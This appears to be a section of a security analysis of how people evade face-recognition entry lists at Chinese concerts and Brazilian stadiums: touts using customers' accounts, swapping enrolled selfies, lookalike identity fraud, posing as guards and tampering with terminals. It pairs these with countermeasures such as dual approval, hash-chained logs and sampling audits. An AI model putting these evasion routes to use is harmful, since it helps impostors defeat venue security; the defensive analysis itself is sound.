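Some touts avoid a name mismatch by using the customer's own account. 3DM's *上海警方抓获多名演唱会黄牛* (2026) republishes a Shanghai police notice about three people who bought concert tickets for others. One of them charged 700 yuan an order, logged in to customers' real-name accounts and used software to bypass the platform's limits. He completed 15 orders before police detained him. Police fined another, who also used customers' accounts, even though he never obtained a ticket.

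Here the ticket is in the name of the person who will attend, so the gate is right to admit them, and the failure is in the queue for tickets. Such attempts are very common. 北京时间's *时团演唱会成功拦截5612万次恶意抢票* (2026) reports that Damai blocked 56.12 million malicious ticket-buying operations around the Shanghai concerts of the pop group 时代少年团 (Teens in Times), and that police solved four cases and caught seven suspects. None of these operations was an attempt to fool an entrance, and the number of people involved is much smaller because software can generate thousands of operations for a single customer.

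Shared accounts would be more dangerous where the organiser collects the faces itself, as Brazilian football clubs do. If an app lets account holders replace their selfie, anyone with the password can enrol a new face. A season-ticket holder could then lend the account to a friend for one match, and the gate would compare the friend with the friend's own photograph. The holder could change the picture back afterwards. A club can prevent this by treating every change of picture as a new enrolment and comparing the new face with the old one.

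### Choosing a victim who looks similar

Serasa Experian, a Brazilian credit information company, described a fraud in September 2026 that could be adapted to football matches, though none of these reports concerns one. Crítica's *Golpe do sósia usa tecnologia para tentar burlar biometria* (2026) reports that criminals use face comparison software to search collections of photographs, some obtained illegally, for people who resemble them. They then try to open accounts in the name of someone who looks similar enough to pass the face check.

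In the lookalike fraud (*golpe do sósia*), the thief chooses a victim who looks like them, whereas identity thieves traditionally start with a victim's data and look for a way to impersonate that person. The thief needs no disguise, so PAD has nothing to detect. Judging by the arithmetic of lookalikes, a large enough collection of photographs will often contain someone the matcher can't distinguish from the thief.

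Serasa Experian blocked 2.86 million attempts at identity fraud in the first half of 2026, 32.9% more than a year earlier. That total covers every kind of identity fraud, so it doesn't measure how common the lookalike method is. The company also sells fraud prevention, so it has a reason to publicise new threats. The method is plausible, and other frauds in Brazil have involved face checks. RedeTV!'s *Golpe do 'falso brinde'* (2026) reports a federal police operation in Minas Gerais against a fraud that used facial biometrics. Police had identified four unauthorised vehicle loans in that case.

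At a stadium, a lookalike would need to resemble the victim only at enrolment. If a Brazilian club compares each new selfie with an official photograph of the person whose tax number the fan gives, a lookalike who passes this check has enrolled their own face under the victim's name. The turnstile will then recognise them easily at every match. If the club makes no such check, the impostor doesn't have to resemble the victim at all.

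Most people who want to see a match can buy a ticket under their own name, so they have no reason to evade identity checks. A fan banned by a court has a reason to, because a second account in another name could hide the ban. A club could look for such accounts by comparing every new face with those of banned fans, but this would also flag some innocent people who look like them.

Serasa Experian recommends that companies not rely on the face alone. They can also check documents and registration data, examine the applicant's device and watch for repeated attempts. For a club, several new accounts from one phone would be a useful warning, but families often share a phone, so staff would have to review each case before refusing anyone.

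### Posing as a guard

People who aren't on the list may try an entrance where staff don't expect a ticket. In August 2026, during the same group's Shanghai concerts, a tout charged a fan 2,000 yuan to get in by posing as a security guard. 老友记TV's *黄牛带时团粉丝冒充保安进演唱会，当场被识破、抓获！* (2026) reports that the pair were found out at the ticket check and that police caught them as they tried to run away.

This short post by a broadcaster describes a failed attempt to pass the check, but doesn't explain what gave the pair away. The attempt cost 2,000 yuan, less than a fifth of the price of the cheapest entered ticket that touts offered for Nanjing. The concerts were different, but a buyer would expect to pay less for a bluff that might end in arrest than for a ticket that should satisfy every check.

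A face matcher helps against someone posing as a guard only if guards have to use it. Large events hire many temporary guards, who may arrive in groups shortly before the public, and a supervisor may not know them by sight. If a uniform or a colleague's word is enough to get through the staff door, better face matching at the public gates won't keep an impostor out. Organisers can put guards on a separate whitelist, with pictures from the security company, and make them pass a face check at the start of each shift. The company would then have to supply its final roster early enough for someone to check it.

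### Records on the device at the door

Someone with no accomplice in the organisation might try to alter the list on the equipment. Trend Micro's *No Entry*, a security company's overview of face recognition terminals for offices, warns that some devices leave data connections exposed or communicate with their management server without adequate protection. An intruder could exploit these weaknesses to copy the stored faces and names or add a new user. The overview also mentions terminals that accept a still picture on a phone, which is a failure of PAD, not of the list.

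These warnings show that the enrolled records may exist in more than one place. An organiser can protect its central database well and still have copies on dozens of terminals, some of them rented and standing in a public area the night before an event. However, the warnings are about office equipment in general and the page has no date, so they don't show that any current stadium gate is vulnerable.

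An added user would pass the gate just as a registered ticket holder does, without a backdoor in the network. But if an intruder adds a record to only one terminal, the central list won't contain it, so comparing the terminal's records with that list will reveal the addition.

### Why a successful disguise would seldom come to light

None of these cases involved an adversarial example, such as printed glasses or a computed pattern of light. This is weak evidence about how often people use them, because the cases that became public were easy to notice. Touts have to advertise, so journalists and police can find them, and the false guard failed in front of staff. Someone who designs a disguise for personal use doesn't need to advertise, and if it works, staff have no reason to notice.

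Even if the listed person arrives later and the operator notices a problem, the most likely explanations would be a shared ticket, a software fault or an accidental match. To confirm an adversarial example, an investigator would need the picture from the gate, the version of the matcher running at the time and preferably the disguise itself. They could then test whether the same face matches without the disguise. Without that test, odd glasses in the photograph are weak evidence, since the wearer might have matched without them.

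Few of the people who know about a successful entry have a reason to publish it. The intruder could face prosecution or a ban. The venue might worry about imitators and its reputation, and the supplier about its other customers. Visitors may be wary too, after the Shanghai police penalised an audience member for an exaggerated post about refusals at the door. Failed disguises are also hard to count, because a refused attacker looks like any other visitor the camera didn't recognise.

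If operators discover 5% of successful disguises and one in five discoveries becomes public, each disguised entry has a 1% chance of being reported. With 20 such entries in a year, the chance of no public reports would be 0.99^20, or 82%. With 500, it would be under 1%. These rates are guesses, but if they are roughly right, a complete absence of reports would be evidence against widespread evasion but would barely help rule out a handful of cases.

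Attackers may also prefer the other methods because a computed disguise takes technical skill and may fail at the gate, whereas buying a genuine ticket takes only money.

### Protecting the list

Most of these cases show a need for better control over who can add a name, which is more an administrative problem than a technical one. No published trial appears to have measured how well such controls work at events, but the Chinese reports give a reasonable idea of the kinds of evasion they need to prevent.

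One basic measure is to require two people to approve every addition, and the first should not be able to choose the second. Suppose ten employees can approve names and two of them work with touts. If the software picks the second approver at random from the other nine, a corrupt employee's request reaches the other corrupt employee one time in nine. The remaining requests go to someone honest, who has to notice that something is wrong.

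An approver who sees only a name and an identity number will struggle to spot a tout's customer, because the customer is a real person with a valid card. The approver needs to know which sponsor, newspaper or official body asked for the place, and to have a guest list directly from that body. Checking 3,000 names against such lists would take 25 hours at 30 seconds each. The organisers of a large concert can afford this, but it won't help if the sponsor itself is selling its places.

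The list also needs a closing time. China's rules already set a limit 24 hours before the concert, but this would not stop the touts in Nanjing, who promised to deliver entered tickets three to seven days ahead. Closing the list a week before the event would leave time for a review. Sponsors' guests sometimes fall ill or change their plans, so the organiser would still need a way to make late changes, preferably with senior approval and a written reason for each. Invitations should go through the same late procedure, because touts also told 韩 and 夏 that organisers issue them one to three days before a concert and that agents buy them for resale.

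A log should record who added, changed or removed each name, at whose request, when and from which device. The people who edit the list must not be able to edit the log. One way to expose tampering is to give each log entry a code that depends on the entry before it:

h_k = H(e_k, h_(k−1))

Here e_k is the k-th entry and H is a cryptographic hash function, which can also be used to detect changes to a model file. Changing an old entry changes its code and every later code. If the organiser sends the latest code to the ticketing company each evening, nobody can rewrite the earlier entries unnoticed. The log can't show that a reason was false when someone entered it, but it preserves that person's name.

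Reviewers can find out whether there is a problem by checking a random sample of the private places. If touts had sold 100 of the 3,000 places, a sample of 90 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those sold. The reviewer could ask the sponsor how it knows each sampled guest, then ask the guest the same question. Late additions and replacement names deserve a larger sample, because a tout who finds a buyer at the last minute has to make one of these changes.

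A test purchase might be more revealing. An organiser, or the police, could buy an entered ticket through a tout in the name of a cooperating person and wait for that name to appear on the list. They could then check the log to see which employee's account had added it. If the name never appeared, the offer was probably a simple fraud. This would also establish how many entered tickets are real, which is unclear from the news reports.

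Trend Micro recommends physically protecting the terminals and their connections, securing their communication with the server, installing updates promptly and monitoring the network. Organisers should also compare the records on every terminal with the approved central list just before the gates open and again after the event. The second comparison could catch a record that somebody added during the event, unless they had already removed it.
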